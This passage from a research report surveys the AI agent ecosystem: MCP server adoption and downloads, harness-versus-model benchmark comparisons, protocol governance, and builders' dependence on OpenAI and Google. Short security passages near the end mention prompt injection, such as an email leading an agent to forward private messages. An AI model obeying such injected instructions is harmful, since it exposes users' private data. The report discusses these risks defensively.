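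The data don't show whether these servers came from people who could not have written one before or from professional programmers who now work faster. The distinction matters a great deal for judging how far the ability to build agents has spread.

### Individuals publish most servers, but companies get most downloads

Individual accounts own 76% of the repositories that Chidambaram and colleagues classified (21,548 of 28,325), and organisations own the other 24%. In Tang and colleagues' less selective data, organisations own fewer than one in five. Companies' real share may be larger, because an individual account can belong to an employee who publishes her work under her own name. An organisation's account can also be misleading. One published 295 repositories that Chidambaram and colleagues suspect came from a template.

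Downloads are concentrated in a small number of servers. Stein separately counted "official" servers, which come from registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub. These provide 8,469 tools, under 5% of the total, but account for 45 million of the 78 million server downloads. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, and on PyPI, another 13 account for 43%. Thousands of people have built MCP servers, but most of the servers have few users besides their developers.

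Tounoussi and colleagues studied the projects that use MCP servers. Developers who want a project's agent to use an MCP server name the server in a configuration file. RedisInsight, a database tool, has such a file for GitHub's server. The researchers found 9,200 of these entries in public repositories and matched 5,975 of them to a known server, yielding 5,138 distinct pairs of project and server. Even if each pair involved a different server, fewer than 7% of the 78,302 candidates would have a visible user.

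That figure certainly underestimates use, because many people keep these files on their own computers or in private repositories. Some matches may also be wrong, since Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured how often they are correct. And an entry shows only that somebody set up a connection, not that an agent used it.

In *Building MCP servers in the real world*, Orosz and Nilsson (2025) gathered accounts from 46 people in software, at companies ranging from new startups to aerospace firms. Engineers at these companies use MCP servers to find bugs, work with old systems, and give colleagues who don't program access to data and tools. People who volunteer accounts like these are likely to be enthusiasts, so the accounts are better evidence of the range of uses than of how common each one is.

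#### Where the builders are

Stein used the IP addresses behind PyPI downloads to estimate where people use action tools, which change something outside the model. The United States accounts for about half of the downloads (57% in the paper's conclusion), and Western Europe for about 20%. China accounts for 5% in the main text and 11% in a comparison table.

These shares are based on data from 528 servers through October 2025. NPM doesn't provide such data. An IP address also shows only where the machine downloading the code is located, so an Indian company that rents servers in Virginia would probably count as American.

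China's share in particular is probably too low, because PyPI has mostly Western users. Six of the 17 marketplaces that Tang and colleagues searched are Chinese, and they hold 56% of the valid listings. This suggests more interest in MCP in China than its 5% share of PyPI downloads would indicate, though it doesn't show that Chinese programmers built the listed projects, since many of the listings repeat projects that appear elsewhere.

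### What do the tools do?

In Stein's data, 67% of tools are for software development and other IT work, and servers that mainly offer such tools receive 90% of downloads. Another 18% of tools support business, finance and customer service, as the shop's refund function would. Servers that mainly offer these tools receive only 5% of downloads.

Tang and colleagues put only 15% of tools in software development and argue that MCP has outgrown that field, which seems to contradict Stein. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define their categories. Stein's largest group covers the design and maintenance of all IT systems, while Tang and colleagues use 18 groups and separate infrastructure, data, the web, security and artificial intelligence from software development. A tool that restarts a web server would probably count towards Stein's 67% but not towards Tang and colleagues' 15%.

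They also count only the tools that builders have published. An unused tool for booking flights counts as much as the most popular coding tool, so the 85% of tools outside software development may account for only a small part of what agents do.

Stein's 90%, by contrast, is probably too high, because programmers are the people most likely to install a server from a package registry. Smithery also records the use of remote servers, where the IT share is about 80%. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, programming made up 58% of the text that models processed in 2025, according to a study that Stein cites. Software is clearly the largest use of agents so far, but its share could be well below 90%.

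The repositories that Chidambaram and colleagues studied give an idea of what else people build. Nearly half are general MCP tooling, and the larger specialised groups include:

- images, audio and video (1,791 repositories);
- email (582);
- finance and trading (568);
- databases (543);
- medicine and biology (423);
- travel booking (330).

Growth in small groups of repositories can be misleading. Repositories about compliance with the EU's AI Act rose from 3 before 2026 to 307 afterwards. A single account can publish 295 template-like repositories, so a few prolific publishers could produce a jump of that size without a wider surge of interest in regulation.

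Chidambaram and colleagues also used a language model to sort repositories by the role MCP plays in them. The model classified 93.7% as using MCP to build something else, such as an agent, a tool or a workflow. The others study, test, extend or secure the protocol, or barely mention it. The model's labels matched the researchers' own also 93.7% of the time, but a program that put every repository in the largest category would do about as well. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.55, which is only moderate agreement. The broad result still holds, since no plausible error rate would make MCP research a large part of the total.

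#### Many people build the same tool

Tang and colleagues found 18 tools on different servers that all send an email through Gmail. One of the projects has 1,015 stars and others have none. Across the whole dataset, 98.5% of the tools that they could classify have at least one alternative that does roughly the same job, and 74% have 20 or more. The researchers identified 58,915 distinct capabilities among 953,172 tools, so a count of tools greatly overstates how many different things agents can do. The categories are imperfect, since 85% of the pairs of tools that shared a category in a test sample were truly comparable.

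About a quarter of the capabilities, including managing pronunciation dictionaries, have only one tool. A builder who relies on such a tool has no ready replacement if its author abandons it.

### From reading to acting

Stein distinguishes action tools from perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it. In Stein's data, action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% for official servers. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

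Usage here means downloads, and the registries count downloads of whole servers. Stein assumes that each download represents one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server offers 15 tools that click and type and five that read the page, each download adds 15 action uses and five perception uses, even if the agent only reads the news. Because so few servers account for most downloads, the popularity of two or three of them could also change the overall share substantially.

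Only 36% of published tools are action tools, and about half are perception tools, which read information. The servers people download most have a higher share of action tools. I think the trend is good evidence that more agents can change things, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

Browser tools also make it harder to tell what an agent is for. The shop's `submit_refund_request` has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser could compare shoe prices or place an order. Such general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads in that group involved tools that can act.

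#### Payments and other high-stakes work

The number of servers with payment tools rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This appears to be about as fast as the growth in public tools of all kinds, which increased 36-fold over the same months.

The total may also include servers that can't pay anyone. Stein describes the servers as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments". The underlying scale runs from tools that only display invoices, through tools that create payment links, to tools that send cryptocurrency directly. Stein sees a trend towards the last kind, which concerns regulators because such transfers are hard to reverse.

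Stein estimated the stakes by matching tools to occupations and using a US government survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people, money and reputations. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than expected for such high-stakes work. Public servers also exist for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but tools for high-stakes occupations usually do the less critical parts of the work. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Private servers may go further, but this method would not detect them.

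### SDK downloads and recorded use

MCP's supporters most often quote download figures for its SDKs, which developers use to write clients and servers. Anthropic reported over 97 million downloads a month in late 2025. By July 2026 the figure was close to half a billion, according to Model Context Protocol's own release post. On the same day, Anthropic reported over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year.

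Half a billion downloads a month come from far fewer builders, because automated tests often run on a fresh virtual machine that downloads every library again. If the shop's programmers run 20 such tests a day, their one refund agent adds 600 downloads in a month, and an agent that starts a new sandbox for each task can add many more. Other libraries may include the SDK, so a programmer can download it without intending to use MCP. The totals don't separate these downloads from those by new builders. The fivefold rise probably reflects real growth in activity, but some of it could come from the same teams running more tests.

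The AI Agent Index reports that 20 of 30 products support MCP and six support A2A. These counts are easier to verify, but they don't measure use either.

A few companies have published figures on how much they use their agents. Uber has more than 1,500 agents active each month, and they carry out 60,000 runs a week, an average of about 40 per agent, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, which summarises a talk by two Uber employees.

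Employees' agents at Pinterest use MCP tools about 66,000 times a month, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. ZenML's *Building a Production Model Context Protocol (MCP) Ecosystem for AI Agents* (2026) reports 844 active users and says Pinterest estimates that the tools save 7,000 hours a month. Each user would then average about 78 tool calls a month, and each call would save a little over six minutes. That seems believable for a tool that fetches data an engineer would otherwise have to look up, but it relies on the company's own estimate.

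These numbers are much more informative than download counts because they measure work that agents did. But they come from large technology companies with their own engineers, so they are weak evidence of what a business with one programmer can build.

### How autonomous are the agents?

Whether an agent with an action tool is autonomous depends on its harness's permissions, such as whether an employee must approve each refund. The studies of public servers don't record these permissions.

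The best available figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues. According to Stein, it found that 68% of those who deploy agents let them take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. That percentage is probably based on far fewer than 306 answers, because only 86 respondents had an agent in use.

An agent can also do something that matters in ten steps. The shop's refund agent needs only four passes through its loop to settle a complaint, so if the employee's approval were switched off, it could refund anyone without reaching the limit. A step limit mostly restricts long projects, such as rewriting a large program, and does little to prevent a quick mistake with money.

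The survey is about a year old, and models have become better at long tasks since then, so builders may have loosened their limits. The newer evidence doesn't settle this. Stein cites a 2026 study in which Anthropic's researchers examined agents built on Claude, but its main finding about those agents concerns the fields they work in. Most of the activity is still in software engineering, with some experiments in finance, health care and cybersecurity. Uber's 60,000 weekly runs could all be short lookups, or a mix of lookups and jobs that last all night. To find out, researchers would need harness records showing how many steps each run took, which actions changed something, and when a person stepped in. Those records belong to the builders and the companies that host their agents.

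## Would outsiders have built the same agents without it?

The number of public MCP tools grew about 36-fold in thirteen months, but the growth alone doesn't show what caused it. One explanation is that the frontier developers' infrastructure made building cheap. If so, an agent built from their parts should cost less or work better than one that runs the same model without those parts.

Another explanation is that the models improved. AutoGPT already had a loop and tools in March 2023, and it may have got stuck mainly because GPT-4 wasn't good enough. If so, a crude harness should do well with a 2026 model, and changing the model should affect results much more than changing the harness.

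Or open-source programmers might have supplied the same parts anyway. If so, there should be working substitutes that predate MCP or came from outside the frontier developers, and agents built on them should perform about as well. All three explanations could be partly true, since better models also give everyone more reason to write harnesses.

Counts of MCP projects can't separate these explanations, because nobody could build an MCP server before MCP existed. Separating them requires knowing whether a server's author would have connected the same service to an agent in some other way. Chidambaram and colleagues found that 384 of their 33,319 repositories were older than the protocol, so some builders added MCP to software they already had. For the rest, the creation date doesn't show what the builder would otherwise have done.

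### What builders had before MCP

LangChain came out two years before MCP, and many other frameworks followed it. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 100 open-source agent frameworks on GitHub. It also identified the ten most common frameworks in 1,575 agent projects, using data up to July 2025. Only one of the ten, OpenAI's Swarm, came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Swarm appeared in 5 projects, while LangChain appeared in 105. About 272,000 GitHub repositories used LangChain.

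These frameworks had serious faults. Wang and colleagues used a language model to summarise 8,710 discussions among developers and sorted the problems by type. Agents often failed to stop when a task was finished, and some called the same tools repeatedly until they hit a limit. Others lost the conversation after a restart, and updates to one library broke another. Developers also commonly had trouble connecting outside services, which the researchers attribute to the lack of standard interfaces. They say MCP eased this but didn't solve it.

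The fragmentation of agent frameworks is some of the better evidence for the frontier developers' contribution. Independent programmers had written plenty of harnesses, but each framework described tools in its own way. Over 80% of developers reported trouble finding the framework that suited them, so another open-source framework would not necessarily have helped.

Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the most popular quarter of projects combine two or more frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. About 378 projects would then account for at least 756 uses of a framework, but the ten leading frameworks appear only 199 times in the whole dataset. The claim could be true only if most of those projects use frameworks outside the top ten.

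### Most official servers wrap an existing web API

Many online services had an interface for programs long before MCP. It was usually a REST API, a set of web addresses through which a program can read or change the service's data. If the shop's sales software has one, `look_up_order` only has to send the order number to the right address and return the answer.

Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, traced the code of 116 official MCP servers to see what their tools do, and could analyse 114 of them. In 87 servers every tool calls the vendor's REST API, and in another 14 some tools do, so 89% of the servers use the API for at least some tools. The other 13 use different routes, such as a direct connection to a database.

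The researchers found that 80 of the 87 servers (92%) that rely entirely on a REST API contain only bare wrappers, tools that pass on the arguments and return the response with little more than routine work such as logging in and handling errors. The other seven add something substantial, such as combining several calls into one result or storing answers for reuse.

The 89% figure is higher than it would be for MCP servers in general, because Mastouri and colleagues only included vendors that publish a REST API. That left 165 of the 279 working repositories they started with. If 89% of those 165 use the API and none of the others do, the share falls to about 52%, so about half of the official servers would still offer access that a programmer could already have had.

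From June 2023, a programmer could have built the same wrappers with function calling, and might not have had to write them by hand. Many vendors publish machine-readable descriptions of their APIs in a format called OpenAPI, and Mastouri and colleagues built a program that turns these descriptions into MCP servers. In their tests, 76% of the sampled tools worked at first and 94% worked after automatic repairs to the descriptions. The same method could produce tools in another format.

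Official servers are useful partly because they offer only some of a vendor's API operations, and models choose less accurately when they have more tools. GitHub's API has over 600 operations, but its server offers 51 tools. Across 42 servers, the median server covers 19% of its vendor's operations, and servers are more likely to cover operations that read data than those that delete it. Without MCP, each builder would have had to choose the tools, or each framework's volunteers would have chosen them for their own users.

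Builders can also use MCP without an official SDK. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. About 81% use an official SDK, and the other 19% implement the client themselves. Those roughly 330 applications still use the standard, but their developers evidently could write the connecting code.

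### Agents that use a command line instead

Some agents use outside services by typing commands, as a programmer would in a terminal. To propose a change to a project on GitHub, the model writes `gh pr create` with a title and a description, and the harness runs the command. The model doesn't need a list of GitHub tools because it learned the commands in training.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a single job. The agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a pull request and count some files. The researchers ran the job with seven harnesses and five models, and checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report.

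Two of the harnesses, pi and Tau, have no MCP support. They completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment, though Tau failed one of twelve later attempts. They also used far fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). With no MCP server attached to any harness, a typical completed run took about 15,000 tokens with pi, 82,000 with OpenAI's Codex and 411,000 with Claude Code. The Claude Code figure comes from only two completed runs, and the harnesses didn't all run the same mix of models.

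In the same experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues made thirteen comparisons of cost with and without MCP, keeping the harness and model the same. MCP was slightly cheaper in the median comparison, at 0.93 times the cost without it, though the ratio ranged from 0.43 to 29. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MCP itself is expensive. Each method failed in 3 of 19 runs.

GitHub is also a favourable case for the command line because it has a mature command-line program that models can use well. The refund shop's database has no such program. The shop's programmers could write a small command for looking up orders, but that would take about as much work as writing a small MCP server.

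Neither MCP tools nor typed commands consistently work better, even when both offer the same functions. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models the same actions in both forms in three simulated environments. One model, Qwen3-14B, scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands on household tasks, but 64.4% with MCP and 59.5% with commands on a simulated shopping site. Most of the six models were small, so the gaps might be narrower for the models that businesses typically use.

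*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares three kinds of agent running the same model: one that clicks through web pages, one with MCP tools, and a minimal one that calls each platform's API from a terminal. It concludes that the minimal agent is enough to automate tasks in business software, though this applies only where an API is available.

Security is a better argument for MCP than performance. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) rates the two methods on 14 points and puts the command line ahead on setup, speed and cost, and MCP ahead on security, governance and scale. These ratings are the paper's own, and they assume that the agent can run any command on the machine. Even so, a command line lets an agent do anything its account can do, while an MCP server offers only the functions its author chose. A programmer working on her own files may accept the risk of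 that wider access, but the shop shouldn't, because its agent reads messages from strangers who may be trying to trick it.

### Keeping the model and changing the harness

If frontier developers' software makes agents more capable, the same model should do better with it than without it. The most striking result from such a comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on them with two harnesses.

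The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

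Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both harnesses at the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the run with OpenAI's context management cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. At the low setting, the gap was much wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the finding.

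Outside builders can use both features in their own harnesses, because both are settings in the Responses API. But they can't fully reproduce the features without OpenAI, which keeps the model's reasoning hidden. The features that made the difference therefore belong to the model API, and the result doesn't show any benefit from the Agents SDK, MCP or a hosted platform.

The same benchmark also supports the view that better models were responsible. OpenAI reports scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with Astra's 62.7% on the neutral harness. If that harness stayed much the same between the tests, replacing Sol with Astra added about 55 points, more than the 36 points gained by changing Astra's harness at the highest setting.

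One benchmark can't settle the question, and this one may exaggerate the harness's importance. A player has to remember what it learned many moves ago, which OpenAI's context management helps with, but a refund that takes four passes doesn't require that kind of memory. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike much of the real world. The Standard harness is also deliberately plain so that companies' models can be compared fairly. An open-source programmer who wanted to win the games would have built a better memory, so the plain harness is a poor guide to what outsiders would have used.

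### Coding and office tasks

On ordinary coding tasks, the choice of harness seems to matter much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code; OpenCode, which is open-source and full-featured; and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness that gives the model only a command line. Mini-SWE-agent cannot shorten a long conversation, so it stops when the context window is full.

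The researchers also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. Repeats matter because an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

The table shows how many of 45 hard programming tasks three of the models solved, averaged where the researchers ran a combination more than once:

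| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 14 | 20.5 | 37 |
| OpenCode | 11 | 27 | 38 |
| Claude Code | 10.5 | 23.5 | 36.3 |

Changing the model from Qwen to Claude more than doubles the number of solved tasks in every harness, while changing the harness rarely shifts that number by more than a few tasks. Even Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Anthropic's harness than in the minimal one on these tasks. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

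There were exceptions. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that the output limit had cut off. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A builder who picks a harness because it suits one model may therefore lose that advantage after switching models.

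Liu and Han's two tests outside programming are closer to office work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited spreadsheets correctly in 87.0% to 88.8% of tasks, whichever harness it used. It scored between 71.3% and 76.0% on data analysis, and the minimal harness had the best single run. Both results come from one model, and neither test involves customers, approvals or a job that lasts for days.

#### Frontier developers' SDKs against an open-source one

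*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's SDKs with deepagents, an open-source harness built on LangGraph, on the same 80 coding tasks. To avoid public tasks that might have leaked into the models' training data, the study used private company code and contest problems published after the models were trained.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks with Anthropic's SDK and 50.0% with deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's Codex SDK and 54.4% with deepagents. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, but 80 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either the developers' SDKs or deepagents. For Claude, the interval for the effect of using Anthropic's SDK instead of deepagents runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better.

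Claude's average also combines opposite results. Anthropic's SDK did 9 points worse on the company code but almost 24 points better on the contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs another test.

The choice of harness affects running costs, but a frontier developer's harness isn't reliably cheaper. Arjmandi estimates that the open-source harness costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Claude and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5, though missing usage records leave the Claude comparison unresolved. But in Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment, the two minimal harnesses were the cheapest by a wide margin. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses, while success rates for the same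 model differed by 0 to 8 points.

#### Studies that found larger effects

Other researchers have found much bigger differences between harnesses. Liu and Han cite one comparison in which the scores of six harnesses spanned 23.8 points and another in which the scores of five spanned 27.4. In the second comparison, though, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the apparent difference between harnesses probably came from how carefully the researchers had set them up.

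An SDK or platform can provide careful setup. A builder who writes her own harness might make the mistake that turned 73% into 19% and never notice. The experiments mostly compare mature, competently maintained harnesses, so they can't show how much worse an amateur's first attempt would be.

Large harness effects also seem more likely when the model has little memory. Liu and Han cite a study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context window held only 20,000 tokens. This fits the ARC-AGI-3 result and suggests that the frontier developers' tools could matter more on very long jobs than on the coding tasks in these comparisons.

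### How much would have happened anyway?

Few of these agents would have worked in 2024 or 2025 without model APIs that support tool calls, unless developers could have used open-weight models instead. Experienced programmers would probably have built much the same agents without the SDKs, using LangGraph, pi or their own code. The comparisons on coding tasks give little reason to think those agents would have performed worse.

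MCP is harder to replace, though most of what its servers do is simple. A shared format is useful only if many companies adopt it, and Anthropic and OpenAI control two of the applications that tool makers most want to reach. An independent programmer could have designed an equally good protocol but couldn't have made Claude or ChatGPT support it. Without a common standard, the shop would have had to connect its order database separately to each chatbot its customers use.

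Coding agents make that repeated work easier every year, so a standard saves less effort. Frontier developers make most of these coding agents, so they also help outsiders build agents in a way that doesn't depend on a protocol or SDK.

The evidence is weakest for people who don't program, such as a customer-service manager who builds a refund workflow in a browser. Every harness comparison here starts with a working harness and measures how many tasks the model completes, not how many people could have set the harness up. A direct test would give the same model and the same job to two groups of office workers, one with a hosted platform and one with only open-source tools, and count how many in each group had a working agent after a week.

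## Does the infrastructure make outside builders dependent on the leading developers?

Builders depend on a supplier when leaving would be hard or expensive and the supplier can change its terms or stop serving them. MCP, A2A and the open-source SDKs create little dependence of this kind, because anyone can copy them and keep using the copies. Models, hosted platforms and the services that hold a company's data create much more. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI tried to withdraw its models from Cursor, a popular coding tool, and Google announced that agents would have to use its own connections to reach Gmail and its other office software.

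### What a builder can take elsewhere

The refund shop's MCP server works with any company's model, and the shop could keep using its copy of the open-source Agents SDK if OpenAI abandoned it. Users of Agent Builder did not have that option because it was closed-source.

Open standards also give builders some bargaining power. A developer that raises its prices risks losing customers who can easily leave, so a builder may pay less for its model even if it never switches. But this bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the leading agent products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Having three suppliers is much better than having one, but builders are still exposed to anything all three do, such as retiring older models.

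### Who decides what goes into MCP and A2A?

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that when one company owns a component, everyone who builds on it must accept that company's plans and release dates. A2A's backers include direct competitors, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the foundation doubts that they would keep cooperating if one of them controlled the rules. The foundation also hosts AGENTS.md; goose, an open-source agent program; and agentgateway, which manages traffic between agents and other systems.

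The foundation's announcement about A2A doesn't explain who pays for the foundation or how it makes decisions. When the Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025, the board took charge of the budget, membership and admission of new projects, while each project kept control of its technical direction. The top-tier paying members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the money therefore came from companies that sell models, cloud services or both.

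Anyone can propose a change to MCP in writing, and a group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it. Under the rules in force when Anthropic donated MCP, the lead maintainers could veto the core maintainers' decisions. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created the protocol at Anthropic. The donation ended Anthropic's ownership of MCP but didn't by itself change who made the technical decisions.

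Neutral governance does protect builders from sudden changes. When the maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, they promised to keep it working for at least twelve months, about twice the notice that OpenAI gave users of Agent Builder. Builders who dislike a change can also fork the protocol (copy it and develop the copy separately). But a fork would be little use to the shop unless Claude and ChatGPT supported it. The companies behind the most popular AI applications would have this power over the standard even without committee seats.

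### OpenAI's attempt to leave Cursor

SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI, in February 2026, and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

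OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, which Musk had bought and which is now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract. It also pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, the violation was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's output.

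The cutoff never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week, and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's flagship model, Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

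Cursor would probably have survived the cutoff anyway. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. An Anthropic co-founder said his company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a builder with several suppliers can cope with losing one.

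Truell also wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". But OpenAI was also Cursor's competitor, because it sells Codex. Even if OpenAI's stated reasons were its real ones, it could decide which models Cursor got. It planned to supply no new models during the notice period, which is a serious handicap for a company whose customers want the latest ones.

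OpenAI is unlikely to care who owns a small builder such as a shoe shop, which uses the ordinary API and has no custom contract that allows cancellation if the business is sold. But if OpenAI closed the shop's account, perhaps by mistake, the shop would probably not get the three months of notice and negotiation that SpaceX got.

### Google's new rules for agents that use Workspace

Google Workspace includes Gmail, Google Drive, Google Docs and other office software. On 24 November 2026, Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release of two ways to connect agents to Workspace. The first is a set of MCP servers, run by Google, that cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. The second is a command-line interface (CLI) for agents that work by typing commands.

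From 1 February 2027, AI agents will have to access Google Workspace through MCP or the CLI, while conventional programs can keep using the older REST APIs, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). But the new contract clause quoted in Smith's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026) requires "a Google MCP" for any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent". It doesn't mention the CLI, so a builder who plans to rely on the CLI should first ask Google whether the terms allow it.

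#### What the rules cost

Google's free tier allows 5,000 MCP requests a day for each project and Workspace service, according to Gerke in *Google zieht die Zügel an*. From 1 April 2027, Google will charge users of its paid tier for every MCP request to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Google claims that more than 99% of active developers fit within the free limits.

The refund shop should be among them. If its agent makes four Gmail requests for each complaint, it can handle 1,250 complaints a day without paying. An agent that keeps calling the REST APIs will get only the free tier's limits, even if its builder pays for more, and will break Google's terms.

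The limits on what the servers can do are a bigger problem for the shop. Smith found that the public Gmail server can search and read messages and create drafts but can't send, reply or forward. Google has tools for these actions but reserves them for partners, and it hasn't explained who can become one. Anthropic advertises that its Workspace connector for Claude can send and forward email. So Claude could email a customer about her refund, but the shop's own agent could only leave a draft for an employee to send. Smith writes for a small technical site, but the article quotes Google's documentation. Google may still open these tools to everyone before February.

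The terms also restrict what builders can do with the data. Google can bar them from keeping indexes and similar records derived from Workspace for more than 30 days. If the shop's agent searches an index of old complaint emails to see how employees settled similar cases, the shop may have to rebuild that index every month. Builders also cannot train models on the data or use it to make a product that competes with Workspace.

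#### The security argument

Google has good reasons to control what agents do in people's inboxes. A prompt injection in an email could make an agent forward private messages. Help Net Security reports that the new routes require a user's confirmation for sensitive actions, such as sending email or changing who can see a file. External agents also need their own identity, so an administrator can tell them apart from ordinary programs and revoke their access. MCP can't make a host ask for consent, so a check on Google's side is stronger than a promise from each builder.

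Vetting might also justify giving some tools only to partners, if Google publishes the criteria and small builders can meet them. The ban on competing products is harder to defend as a security measure.

MCP's openness doesn't help the shop here. Anyone can write an MCP server for Gmail, but many of the existing ones probably rely on the REST API, which agents are not allowed to use from February. The standard lets any agent communicate with Google's server, but Google decides which tools the server offers.

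Google can also change those tools at any time. It presents this as a benefit, because agents that look up the available tools on each run get improvements automatically. Google says its MCP tools save tokens by returning summaries instead of raw data. The shop would then depend on Google's summary to include the order number and the detail about the split sole.

### What it costs to switch each layer

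The shop can estimate its dependence by asking what it would have to do to replace each part of its refund agent:

| Layer | What the shop would have to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Change the model's name and settings, adjust the instructions, retest | Low for two tools; higher for an agent tuned to one model |
| Harness | Rewrite the agents, approvals and guardrails for another library; finish or abandon paused runs | Moderate |
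| Protocol | Wrap the same lookup and refund functions in another message format | Low, but useful only if AI applications support the new format |
| Tools and data | Nothing for its own order database; for Gmail, move the company's email elsewhere | Very low or very high |
| Hosting | Rebuild triggers and permissions, move credentials and records | Moderate for code; high for a workflow made on a no-code platform |

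#### Models that expire

Builders often have to change models even when they want to keep the one they're using. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after GPT-5 came out. A program that still calls them will then get an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that builders fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) will stop working the same day.

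TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December, Google sends requests for the retired Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models instead of returning an error. The shop's agent would keep running, but it might judge complaints differently even if no one had changed its code. An error message might be safer for an agent that pays out money.

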